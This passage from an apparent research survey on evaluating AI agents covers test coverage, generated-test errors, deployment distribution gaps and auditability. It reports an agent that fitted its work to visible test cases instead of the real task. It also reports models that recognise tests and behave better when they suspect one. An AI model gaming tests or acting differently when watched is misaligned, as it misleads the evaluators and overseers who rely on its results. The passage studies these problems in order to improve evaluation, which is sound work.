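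The measured drop also depended on the grader. On the shop's generated tests, automatic database checks showed no drop from the constant transfers, because an agent can pass some of these checks by doing nothing, as in the original τ-bench. Grading by a language model that read the conversations showed a drop of 20 points.

Yadav recommends reporting results for each requirement separately. On the 12 tests that needed the cancellation tool, the pass rate fell by 67 points, a drop too large to miss. However, Yadav knew which tool was missing. A developer who didn't know what had broken would have to check all 30 requirements, and at the usual 5% significance level, chance would produce one or two apparent changes each time. Three tests per requirement, each run once, are also too few to distinguish a real change from noise. When Yadav ran the seven hand-written cancellation tasks three times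 each, the intact agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts, all on the same task.

There is weak evidence that more varied tests helped. A set of 30 ordinary cases detected none of the defects, while 5 of 20 random sets of 30 tests, mixing all three kinds, detected the constant transfers. The mixed sets also differed in which requirements they covered, so the kind of test may not be the only reason for the difference.

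The study is small, and its defects were planted and modelled on documented failures, so it doesn't show how often the grid would catch natural regressions. The headline result also depends on the threshold, since the grid detects two defects if a drop of more than five points is enough and none if the drop has to exceed 15. Regardless of these details, arithmetic will always make a local fault hard to see in the average of a large, varied set of tests.

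### When the generated tests are wrong

Language models make it easy to write tests for a list of obligations, but some of the tests they write are wrong. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) presents a system from Apple that generates tests using only a tool specification, meaning the names, descriptions and parameters of the available tools. The system writes a user's request, the tool calls a good agent should make, and invented outputs for those calls.

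They tried it on seven public specifications with 14 to 64 tools each. For six of them, every tool appeared in at least one test. The largest, for the drawing program Illustrator, has 64 tools, and the tests used 36 of them (56%).

They then had another language model grade the tool calls in the generated tests:

| Aspect of the tool calls | Share of test records with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Choice of tools | 77% |
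| Order of calls, where there were several | 71% |
| Arguments passed to the tools | 42% |
| Everything together | 31.7% |

The average score was 0.91 out of 1, which looks much better than these shares because most errors took away only part of the marks. About two thirds of the records still had at least one flaw. In a typical case, the request implied that the agent should keep a value in Redis, a data store, for a limited time, but the expected call left out the expiry setting.

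Because agents are graded against the expected calls, such an error could cause an agent that correctly set an expiry time to lose marks, while one that made the same error would pass. In another type of error, 3 of the 893 expected calls used real commands from the version-control program Git that weren't in the specification, so an agent with access only to the listed tools couldn't make those calls.

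The two-thirds figure is only a rough estimate of how many tests were flawed. A judge from a different company gave nearly the same average for the tool calls, but both judges were language models, and Karumuri and colleagues haven't compared the judges' scores with human judgments. The tests also came from a small, cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes.

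Even with correct tests, full tool coverage would be a modest achievement, because a single call counts a tool as covered. The Git tools have an average of 11 parameters, nearly all optional, and a tool with 11 optional parameters can be called with 2,048 different combinations of them.

Human review can remove many bad tests. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) had at least two people independently examine each generated scenario for *Guardian Agent Bench*, and kept only those that both approved. Reviewers rejected scenarios for problems such as ambiguous requests, incorrect expected steps and unrealistic tool outputs. The final benchmark has 580 scenarios.

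The researchers also dropped scenarios with several equally good solutions, because these made grading inconsistent. This narrows what the benchmark covers. Airline passengers, for example, will often be happy with any of several flights, and a benchmark built this way would leave out such requests.

Hand-written tests can contain errors too, as τ-bench's airline tasks show. A coverage report should therefore count only tests that someone has checked, or at least state how many are unchecked.

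### The code around the model

Code coverage is more informative for an agent's scaffold than for its model, because the scaffold is ordinary software full of conditions such as "if the refund exceeds 200 euros, ask a member of staff". A test suite fully covers that condition when it includes a refund above the limit and one below it.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents, including OpenHands and OpenClaw. It concentrated on the part of the scaffold that depends on the model's output, since this code has to handle whatever the model writes. The tests ran 44% of that code's lines on average, ranging from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code, whose developers had built reusable tools for simulating realistic model responses.

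In a random sample of 700 conditions from this code, the existing tests fully covered 179, partly covered 172 and never reached the other 349.

| Conditions | Fully covered |
|---|---|
| Handling tool calls | 63 of 165 (38%) |
| Recovering from errors | 9 of 51 (18%) |
| Orchestration, or coordinating the agent's steps | 14 of 98 (14%) |
| Policy guards | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The last row comes from a separate classification of the same 700 conditions. The first three rows group conditions by purpose, while "policy guard" describes how the decision is made, so a condition can appear in both classifications.

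Xiong and colleagues suggest that policy guards are better covered because they are easy to test. A developer can replace the policy check with a stand-in that returns "allowed" or "forbidden" and see what the agent does next. Orchestration often depends on everything that has happened so far, which is much harder to reproduce. The high figure for policy guards is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a test with a stand-in can show that the airline's agent stops when the check forbids a refund, but not that the real check adds up the refunds correctly.

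To find out how many faults the existing tests would catch, the researchers planted small errors in the code that depends on the model. The tests detected an average of 34% of them. Roughly 38% were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting them. The tests therefore missed more than four in ten of the errors they reached.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

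The ten agents in this study rank in almost the same order by share of lines covered as by share of planted errors detected, with only one adjacent pair swapped. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a test can't detect an error in code it never runs. Projects with high coverage may also have more careful developers who write better checks.

The same researchers built a tool, HarnessTester, that looks for uncovered code and generates tests to reach it. It is also designed to keep the test data realistic, for example by giving each imitated tool call all the fields that the real code would expect. They tried it on 250 bugs that developers had found and fixed in the ten agents, giving it the location of each bug but no description of it. Its tests revealed 43 of the bugs, while the best general-purpose test generators revealed two.

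Without help producing realistic data, the same tool revealed only 15 bugs. That help also roughly doubled the coverage that the generated tests added. Realistic data may have improved both coverage and bug detection, so the experiment can't show that the added coverage caused the tool to find more bugs.

HarnessTester found 88 previously unreported bugs in recent versions of the agents, and the developers have confirmed 69. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser and is meant to remove passwords and other secrets from the history it saves. It skipped any secret in a list inside another list. A test with a simple list would have run the same statement and passed. A test could find the bug only if it used a nested list and checked the saved file.

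*FLARE* (2026) generates varied inputs for multi-agent systems, using coverage to guide the search. It reached higher coverage than three other tools and found failures that they didn't report, including four in which agents took their turns in the wrong order. But the other tools may have had no way to detect such failures. FLARE found five ordinary crashes, which any tool can detect, while one of the tools with lower coverage found six.

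Research on conventional software is a reason for caution about coverage measurements. Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and also find more faults, so a correlation between coverage and faults found may only reflect suite size. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes that found no strong correlation between coverage and a suite's effectiveness after controlling for its size.

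*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) compared three standard criteria on programs written by language models, which are not themselves agents, and found that the choice of criterion made little difference. The generated tests triggered 25% to 78% of the faults, depending on the model and benchmark, but detected at most 10%, so a faulty program often misbehaved during a test that still passed.

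*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how much of the prompt describing a program's intended behavior is covered by its tests. Among test suites of the same size, those with higher coverage found more faults. On one benchmark, tests guided by this measure detected 49% of the faults, compared with 18% for tests guided by code coverage. This suggests that the choice of what to count matters more than the percentage covered, although the result may not carry over to agents.

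For agents, low coverage is a good reason to expect undetected faults, but high coverage is only weak evidence that few remain. A better experiment would compare agent test suites of equal size but different coverage, and count the naturally occurring faults each one finds. Yadav's comparison of ordinary and mixed tests comes closest, but it used planted defects and found an effect for essentially only one of them.

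### Choosing what to count

Rabanser and colleagues write that code coverage doesn't apply to agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on a vast number of combinations of inputs, tool calls and environment states. They think counting clusters of similar behaviour, abilities or known kinds of failure may be more informative than relying on coverage of the possible inputs alone. They propose this for future research and haven't tested these alternatives.

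The objection to code coverage is convincing for the model but too broad for the whole agent, because Xiong and colleagues found many bugs in poorly tested scaffolds. The doubts about inputs fit Yadav's results better. A grid of requirements had no natural place for the behavioural defect of the agent that transferred everyone to a human. In the airline's hand-written tasks, the share of conversations with a transfer rose from 36% to 84%. A list of behaviours that included transfers would have shown the increase immediately.

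Yadav suggests building such a list from the actions available to the agent, with an entry for each tool call, refusal and transfer, but hasn't tried it either. Using the list could take little effort, since software can read these actions from records of past runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) already proposes computing coverage from recorded production runs, without any new tests.

A list of behaviours can still omit something important, as the grid did with the 24-hour rule. Generating tests without using the list can reveal such omissions. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) does this for benchmarks of unsafe tool use. It derives safety rules from a benchmark, then searches for unsafe behaviour that those rules fail to prevent. Increasing the number of generated cases from 10 to 100 uncovered more such behaviour, but with diminishing gains. Complete coverage is unattainable in practice, according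 to the paper.

Counting behaviours also makes coverage depend on the agent. An evaluator can tell whether a test covers "transfers the customer to a human" only after the agent has run it, and two agents can have different coverage on the same 90 tests. A bad agent may even score higher, because its unnecessary transfers and wrong tool calls will trigger more of the listed behaviours. To compare two airline agents fairly, an outsider would also need coverage of conditions that neither agent controls, such as the passenger's request and the state of the records.

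## Gaps between test conditions and deployment conditions

Coverage compares tests with a written list. An airline choosing an agent also has to compare the tests with what its own passengers do. A distribution gap is any difference between the tests and the passengers' behavior that can change the measured result.

### Four kinds of gap

An evaluation may omit situations that occur in deployment. Suppose an agent must undo a passenger's check-in before it can change their flight. If no test includes a checked-in passenger who wants a different flight, the score does not measure whether the agent undoes the check-in first.

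The tests may also include the right situations in the wrong proportions. For example, difficult refunds might make up 10% of the tests but 40% of the airline's requests. If the evaluator reports a success rate for each kind of request, the airline can correct the overall score with importance weights.

A specification can omit an attribute that affects the agent's performance. The airline's program above records the passenger's language, the request, the fares and the state of the lookup tool, but not how passengers provide information. Suppose all the test passengers write their own messages, while a third of real passengers who want a refund paste in a long email thread. An agent that handles 80% of refunds when passengers write their own messages and 50% when they paste in a thread would score 80% in the test and 70% in use. The test and real conversations could still match on every recorded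 attribute, so comparing those attributes would not reveal the difference.

Finally, the agent may find cues that distinguish tests from deployment. Every test passenger might have an email address ending in "example.com", or the records in every test database might end on the same day in 2023. An agent that is more careful when it suspects a test will do worse with real passengers than with test passengers, even if their requests are identical.

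| Gap | Airline example | Can a formal specification expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Situation never tested | Flight change after check-in | Yes, if deployment records use the same attributes |
| Wrong frequency | Difficult refunds: 10% of tests, 40% of use | Yes, if the airline has counted its requests |
| Omitted attribute | Pasted email threads | No, until somebody adds the attribute |
| Cues that reveal a test | Addresses ending in "example.com" | Only for cues that somebody has listed |

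To find any of these gaps, the airline needs both a specification of the tests and a description of its deployment, written in the same terms.

### Combinations that occur only in deployment

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined set-difference combinatorial coverage, a measure for finding untested situations. They developed it to compare machine learning data sets, for example to predict how a model trained on one will perform on another. Ordinary t-way coverage measures a data set against all the combinations that could occur. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that set-difference coverage compares the data sets only with each other, since neither has to contain the other.

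Let $D^t$ be the combinations of $t$ attribute values that appear in the deployment data, and $T^t$ those that appear in the tests. The measure is the share of deployment combinations that are missing from the tests:

$$\text{SDCC}^t(D,T)=\frac{|D^t\setminus T^t|}{|D^t|}.$$

The metric is 0 if the tests contain every combination found in deployment and 1 if they contain none. Lower is better, unlike with ordinary coverage.

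Suppose the airline has three tests and finds four kinds of conversation in its records:

| | Request | Records | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | change | agree | English |
| Test 2 | refund | agree | German |
| Test 3 | refund | conflict | English |
| Deployment 1 | change | agree | English |
| Deployment 2 | change | agree | German |
| Deployment 3 | refund | conflict | German |
| Deployment 4 | refund | agree | English |

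The tests include every individual value, so the measure is 0 for $t=1$. The deployment data contain ten pairs of values, and the tests lack two of them: a booking change in German, and conflicting records in German. The measure is therefore 20% for pairs. For full combinations it is 75%, because only the first kind of conversation matches a test exactly.

The order of the two data sets matters. Swapping them gives the share of tested pairs that the airline hasn't seen in deployment. That share is 11%, because only one of the nine tested pairs (conflicting records in English) is missing from deployment.

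The measure counts a pair that occurs once in the airline's records as much as one that occurs every few minutes. If the four kinds of conversation made up 60%, 25%, 5% and 10% of use, 30% of conversations would contain an untested pair. That figure is probably more useful to the airline than the 20%. The measure also tends to rise as the airline adds more records, because a larger sample contains more rare pairs. Two airlines' figures are therefore comparable only if they used similar numbers of conversations.

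### Comparing the conversations themselves

The airline can find an attribute missing from its list only by looking at something else, such as the text of the conversations. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content usually get similar numbers. Software can then calculate the similarity of any two texts and average it within a data set or between two data sets.

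Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used this method to compare two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One calculation used the words in each prompt, weighting rare words more heavily, and the other used embeddings from a small neural network.

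| Average similarity | By words | By neural embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were therefore more than three times as similar to each other as to ordinary traffic. This is good evidence that they aren't a random sample of that traffic, but the traffic may still include prompts like them. A set of refund requests would also be much more similar to each other than to the average message an airline receives, even if real passengers had written all of them. To find untested requests, the airline could instead calculate the distance from each real request to the nearest test and read the requests with the largest distances.

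Kaur also measured the distance between whole data sets. One of the measures, maximum mean discrepancy, takes account of the similarity within both sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k}(T,T)+\overline{k}(D,D)-2\,\overline{k}(T,D),$$

where $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity between texts from the two sets in brackets. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. On this and a second distance measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). An evaluator who ran both benchmarks couldn't assume that ordinary use lies somewhere between them.

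Kaur adds that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents only ordinary use. Deployment also includes deliberate attacks, which the benchmark designers meant to imitate, so a benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary conversations and still resemble real attacks. Testing that would require a large public collection of attack traffic, and Kaur doesn't know of one. Kaur argues that building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

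### A classifier as a measure of the gap

Another method is to train a classifier to tell test conversations from real ones. The airline mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on some of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than 50% on average.

With the airline's two kinds of request, the best strategy is to guess "test" for every simple booking change and "deployment" for every difficult refund. It is right for 90% of the tests and 40% of the real requests, so its accuracy is 65%. In general, the best possible accuracy $A$ limits how far the two scores can differ:

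$$|\text{score}(a,P_{\text{test}})-\text{score}(a,P_{\text{deploy}})|\le 2A-1.$$

Here the limit is 30 percentage points, and the actual difference was 16.5. But the limit holds only for the best possible classifier. If the airline's own classifier gets 52% right, the distributions may be nearly the same, or the classifier may be too weak to tell them apart.

A classifier can also tell tests from real conversations by a difference that doesn't affect the agent. For example, if a language model plays the test passengers and never makes spelling mistakes, the classifier could identify nearly all the tests from spelling alone, even though spelling may not affect the agent. The airline should therefore find out which features the classifier used, add them to some of the tests, and check whether the agent's success rate changes. Doing this with pasted email threads would add an attribute that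 the specification had omitted.

### What a perfect result implies for other conditions

If an agent passes every test, the results put an upper bound on its failure rate, but only for the test distribution. Kaur shows that applying this bound to deployment requires an assumption about how the deployment distribution relates to the test distribution.

One such assumption is that no situation is more than $c$ times as common in deployment as in the tests. The failure rate in deployment then can't exceed $c$ times the failure rate under the test distribution:

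$$\sum_s P_{\text{deploy}}(s)f(s)\le c\sum_s P_{\text{test}}(s)f(s),$$

where $f(s)$ is the probability of failure in situation $s$. After 520 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit for the test distribution is 0.57%. With $c=4$, which is the ratio for difficult refunds in the example, the limit for deployment is about 2.3%.

If the tests leave out a situation, $c$ is infinite and there is no limit. The ratio also has to hold for individual situations, not just for the categories on the airline's list. The frequency of refund requests could differ fourfold between testing and deployment, while the frequency of refund requests with a pasted email thread differs a hundredfold.

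### What existing benchmarks leave out

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, argue that the main weakness of agent evaluation is the choice of test distribution. They rated seven benchmarks on eight dimensions, three of which concern the deployment context: operational limits such as time and budget, social context, and the consequences of failure. No benchmark had any of these three as a core target. SWE-bench partly covered operational limits, JailbreakBench partly covered consequences, and AgentDojo partly covered both. None meaningfully covered social context, such as a user who applies emotional pressure.

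These ratings are the researchers' own judgements about benchmarks they selected, so they illustrate the problem of omitted attributes but don't measure how common it is.

Qi and colleagues then tested 13 systems on 100 scenarios of their own. In one, a user asks the agent to send confidential material to an outside auditor and says the legal department has approved it. The systems did well on ordinary tasks but badly on safety, where the median system passed 5 of 22 scenarios.

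The results also show how much the mix of scenarios affects the score. One model, Qwen3-32B, passed all 60 scenarios on reliability, resistance to hidden instructions, and operating limits, but only 4 of the 40 on safety and social pressure, for a total score of 64%. If 2% of an airline's conversations resembled those 40 scenarios and the rest resembled the other 60, the model would succeed about 98% of the time. The test score would greatly underestimate its overall success rate at that airline, but the model would still fail about 90% of the conversations involving safety and social pressure.

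Qi and colleagues' framework requires an estimate of how often each kind of situation arises in practice. However, the 100 scenarios are synthetic, and the study contains no deployment data. It therefore demonstrates how to compare systems but doesn't show that the scenarios are representative. They describe deployment logs as the natural next step.

### Tasks from real companies

A more direct way to reduce the gap is to get tasks from companies that already use agents. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies and kept features that benchmark designers often remove, such as vague requirements and information scattered over several documents. The best combination of model and agent product, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex.

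Lu and colleagues present the low scores as evidence of a substantial gap between research and production, but a score of 64 on hard tasks doesn't measure that gap by itself. They would need to compare it with results on benchmark tasks that match the companies' tasks in difficulty and grading, and differ only in where they came from. The models are also several releases old.

A test made up of real tasks doesn't necessarily include each kind of task as often as it occurs in deployment. Average scores ranged from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources, so a company's expected score depends heavily on its mix of work.

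A system can also work well in one organisation and poorly in another that uses it for the same purpose. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reviews 28 cases in which deployed systems fell short of expectations. One was a widely used sepsis prediction model that did well in its developer's validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases in an outside study. Its deployment context evidently needed a narrower description than "patients in hospital".

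### Visible and hidden cases

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures a gap directly by applying the same scoring formula under two sets of conditions. It has 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. The agent can use some cases while it works, and its final product must then handle hidden ones. The researchers could compare the two scores on 21 of the tasks.

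For the three strongest models they compared, the average score was 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. Across all 14 models, the average difference was 18 points. It varied with how the hidden cases related to the visible ones:

| Hidden and visible cases | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 10.6 points |
| Visible cases came with their answers | 20.9 points |
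| Different by design | 23.8 points |

The apparent doubling of the loss under changed conditions in the last figure depends on two tasks. One required a method for detecting faults in machines the agent had no data from, and the other a method for filling gaps in satellite images of new regions. Scores on these tasks fell by 67 to 70 points. Without them, the average loss for cases that differed by design is 9.0 points, slightly less than for cases drawn in the same way. New conditions can therefore cause severe losses, though they often didn't in this benchmark.

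The 10.6-point gap shows that comparing distributions can miss a drop in performance. If the visible and hidden cases come from the same distribution, a comparison of their attributes should find little difference, yet the products did worse on the hidden ones because the agents had fitted their work to particular cases. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, was supposed to speed up a version of the Python language, but instead sped up the practice programs. An airline that has adjusted its agent to pass 50 known tasks therefore needs to test it on new tasks drawn from the same distribution, even if the original 50 represent its passengers well.

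The agents also underestimated the gap, expecting their products to do 5.5 points worse on the hidden cases, less than a third of the actual difference. More checking didn't help much, because the agents' checks resembled the cases they already had.

### Where deployment frequencies could come from

Qi and colleagues suggest four sources for choosing scenarios: deployment logs, incident reports, collections of past attacks, and experts' lists of risks. Only logs can normally show how often a scenario occurs. Twelve complaints about wrong refunds prove that the problem occurs, but the airline can't turn them into a rate unless it knows how many refunds the agent handled and how many affected passengers complained.

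An airline that hasn't launched its agent yet can start with records of passengers' conversations with its human staff. Counting how often each kind of request occurs takes fairly little work. If 400 of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations involve difficult refunds, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A more serious problem is that passengers may behave differently with software, for example by asking shorter questions or trying more often to trick it. The records also leave out people who gave up before they reached anyone.

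Customer conversations contain names, travel plans and sometimes medical details, so the airline can't publish them. It could have a program extract the attributes of each conversation and release only the totals. Developers have done something similar for chatbots. Anthropic's tool Clio has a language model summarise conversations and group the summaries, so that analysts see common topics rather than individual chats. OpenAI has published a study of ChatGPT use in which software classified the messages. These studies show what people do with a general chatbot, but their categories are too broad to measure how common refunds with conflicting records are at an airline.

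Publishing totals can still reveal something about a person if only one or two conversations share a combination of attributes. The usual remedy is to withhold small groups, but this removes the rare situations that testers most need to know about. Suppose the airline withholds every combination with fewer than 50 conversations. Refund requests in German during a fault in the lookup tool made up 0.4% of draws in the earlier program. That would be about 40 conversations in a log of 10,000, so they would be missing from the published data. The airline can at least publish the share of conversations it withheld, say 15%, so that outsiders know how much of the deployment distribution is missing.

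The airline can also use real conversations as tests. It draws a random sample, removes personal details, restores the database to its state at the time, and lets a new version of the agent write the next reply. OpenAI has tested models on past ChatGPT conversations in a similar way. A random sample of real conversations has a big advantage over one generated from a specification, because it has roughly the right frequencies even for attributes nobody thought to list, such as pasted email threads.

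However, a recorded conversation is a good test only of the agent's next step. If the new agent asks a question that the old one didn't, the recording contains no answer, so a simulated passenger has to take over, which introduces the errors that simulated passengers make. Recordings also can't include requests that depend on a tool the airline has just added.

### Changes after release

Even an accurate deployment distribution becomes outdated. If a storm grounds flights and the share of difficult refunds rises from 40% to 70% for a week, the first airline agent's expected score falls from 73% to 56.5%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Passengers also adapt, and more of them will mention a lawyer once they learn that doing so gets them a quicker refund.

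Published frequencies therefore need dates, and the airline should recount at regular intervals. With 1,000 conversations a week and a normal share of 40%, chance alone would not usually produce a week at 47%. To find new situations, the airline can recalculate set-difference coverage with each month's records and read the combinations that appear for the first time.

Many companies seem poorly prepared for gaps between test and deployment conditions. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Of these, 63% had low confidence that updating the model improved the product, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria.

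### When the agent recognises a test

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that language models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its own testing before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

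Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its recent models. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

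Suppose an agent follows the airline's policy 99% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests and 5% of real conversations, it will follow the policy in 98.6% of tests and 90.5% of real conversations. Drawing more scenarios from the same program won't reduce this difference, because they will contain the same cues. Of 1,000 tests, only about 40 would show how the agent behaves when it isn't suspicious, and those 40 may be unusual in other ways.

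Tests may overrepresent situations that are rare in deployment. If forged receipts appear in one test in ten but only one real conversation in 10,000, an agent that knows this has good reason to suspect a test whenever it sees a forged receipt. This suspicion alone doesn't distort the test result, because the agent would be just as suspicious of a forged receipt in a real conversation. The distortion comes from cues that appear only in tests, such as artificial email addresses.

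A formal specification makes it easy to check a suspected cue. The evaluator can run the same scenarios twice, once with "example.com" addresses and once with realistic ones, and compare the results. If the agent does better with the artificial addresses, the evaluator has found a gap and can remove it. If the results are the same, that cue probably doesn't matter, but the agent may still be using another that nobody has thought of.

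## Could a formal specification make agent evaluations auditable?

An airline that finds one suspicious cue in a test will want to know how many other tests contain it. It usually can't find out, because developers tend to publish only a score and a general description of the tasks. An evaluation is auditable if an outsider can check it without taking the developer's word. A formal specification would make that check much easier, but the outsider would need several other records too.

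### What an auditor would need

Suppose the developer of the airline's agent reports that it passed 94% of its tests. To check this figure and assess what it means for the airline, an auditor would need five kinds of material.

| Material | What the auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Specification, with its libraries and a dated history of changes | See which conditions the tests could include, and whether the developer removed any after a bad result |
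| Sampler, settings and random seeds | Regenerate the test cases and find any that are missing from the results |
| Logs of every run, with the final database, the agent's version and the grader | Grade the runs again and recalculate the success rate for each kind of request |
| Coverage report, with the list of obligations and of dropped attributes | Recalculate coverage with smaller bins or larger combinations |
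| Deployment statistics, with dates and counting rules | Reweight the score and list the combinations that occur in use but not in the tests |

BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a standard on turning scenarios into test cases, has a similar list for individual driving tests. Each test case must have an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and expected results.

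Suppose the logs show that the agent passed 893 of 950 runs, which is indeed 94%. But when the auditor runs the sampler with the published seed, it produces 1,000 test cases, so 50 are missing from the logs. If the agent failed all 50, its real success rate was 89.3%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a server crash, but the auditor now knows to ask about the missing runs.

A developer who publishes the seed could still have tried twenty seeds and reported the best result. With 100 tests per seed and a true success rate of 89.5%, the best of twenty results would be about 95% on average. To rule this out, the developer could first publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the files) of the agent's files and the specification. Somebody else would then pick the seed. This works less well if the agent calls another company's model over the internet,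 because the developer can't hash files it doesn't have. It can only record the model's version name and trust the supplier not to change what runs under that name.

The seed reproduces the test cases but not the agent's answers, so the auditor must also repeat some of the tests to check that the logs are genuine. With a hundred repeats, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the auditor can detect a large fabrication but not a small one.

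An auditor could inspect the logs and the airline's records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions, although the public would then have to trust the auditor.

### The precedent in driving

Vehicle regulators moved in this direction on 24 June 2026, when the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with the same technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union, which recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template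 that other countries, including the United States and China, can turn into national law.

The UN Regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a waiting time of about one month, which doesn't fit the notice.)

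A manufacturer has to describe its system's ODD. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists what the description must include: geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting, and other road users. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for controlling risk from design onwards. Once the vehicles are on the road, it has to monitor them and report safety-related events.

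The rules rely on these duties more than on fixed tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in the minutes that accompany GRVA's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. (GRVA is the working party that drafted the rules.)

The Regulation does require evidence of coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. The safety case must explain how the manufacturer selected scenarios to provide "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" used to decide what is reasonable. Assessors then check whether simulations, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case.

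However, none of the quoted paragraphs sets a required coverage figure or asks for a machine-readable ODD. One manufacturer could count pairs of conditions while another counted every full combination, which would make their percentages hard to compare. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it would have good reason to point out a stricter rule if one existed.

The rules are more specific about the format of driving data. According to Sidley, the technical regulation requires vehicles to record safety-related data, which investigators must be able to retrieve electronically in standard formats. An authority could therefore load a vehicle's records into a program but might have to read its ODD as ordinary prose. An older EU regulation for driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its original text makes the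 ODD one entry in an information document, which the manufacturer supplies in triplicate with any drawings on A4 paper.

Work on the guidance may bring the descriptions closer to a formal language. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed replacing the vague word "parameters" with "attributes and their respective values" in a sentence on how parts of an ODD depend on each other. The shuttle's lower speed limit in rain is one such dependency. But a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make the guidance's examples optional and have authorities assess each safety case on its own merits. This suits a field where vehicles differ so much, but it also means nobody should rank manufacturers by the coverage figures they submit.

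China has gone further than a template by publishing a mandatory standard in July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. China's representative told GRVA that the national rules build on the international draft and add more detailed provisions.

### What rules for AI systems ask for

The EU AI Act's nearest equivalent to an ODD is a system's "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance to suit this purpose. They must also use sufficiently representative data and keep dated, signed test reports.

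That covers much of the auditor's table, though the Act doesn't prescribe a notation for the conditions of use or a measure of coverage. "Handling booking changes and refunds for airline passengers" is a recognisable purpose, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the tests included conflicting records.

Under the Act's original timetable, most of the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the uses concerned. The duties would probably not apply to the airline's agent in any case, because customer service is not on the list of high-risk uses. For such an agent, the main duty is to make sure passengers know they are dealing with an AI system.

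*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), from an international group of researchers, companies and officials, addresses agents more directly, with ten principles for managing their risks. It places auditability under design and development, and "validated deployment" under testing and deployment. This order makes sense because an auditor can't recover logs that the agent was never designed to keep. The document sets out scientific priorities and isn't binding. It also says the practices and evidence behind its principles vary considerably in maturity, and it lists benchmarks that better match real-world reliability among the research still to do.

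The same report observes that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects. This makes audits harder in practice. The developer holds the test logs, the airline holds the records of real conversations, and a third company may run the model, so an auditor would need agreements with all of them.

Reporting standards for evaluations mostly concern prose documents. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) mentions datasheets, which describe data sets, and model cards, which describe a model's uses and measured performance. A developer can complete a model card without publishing a single test case. The International Network's guidance on automated evaluation doesn't offer a common format for describing the conditions of use.

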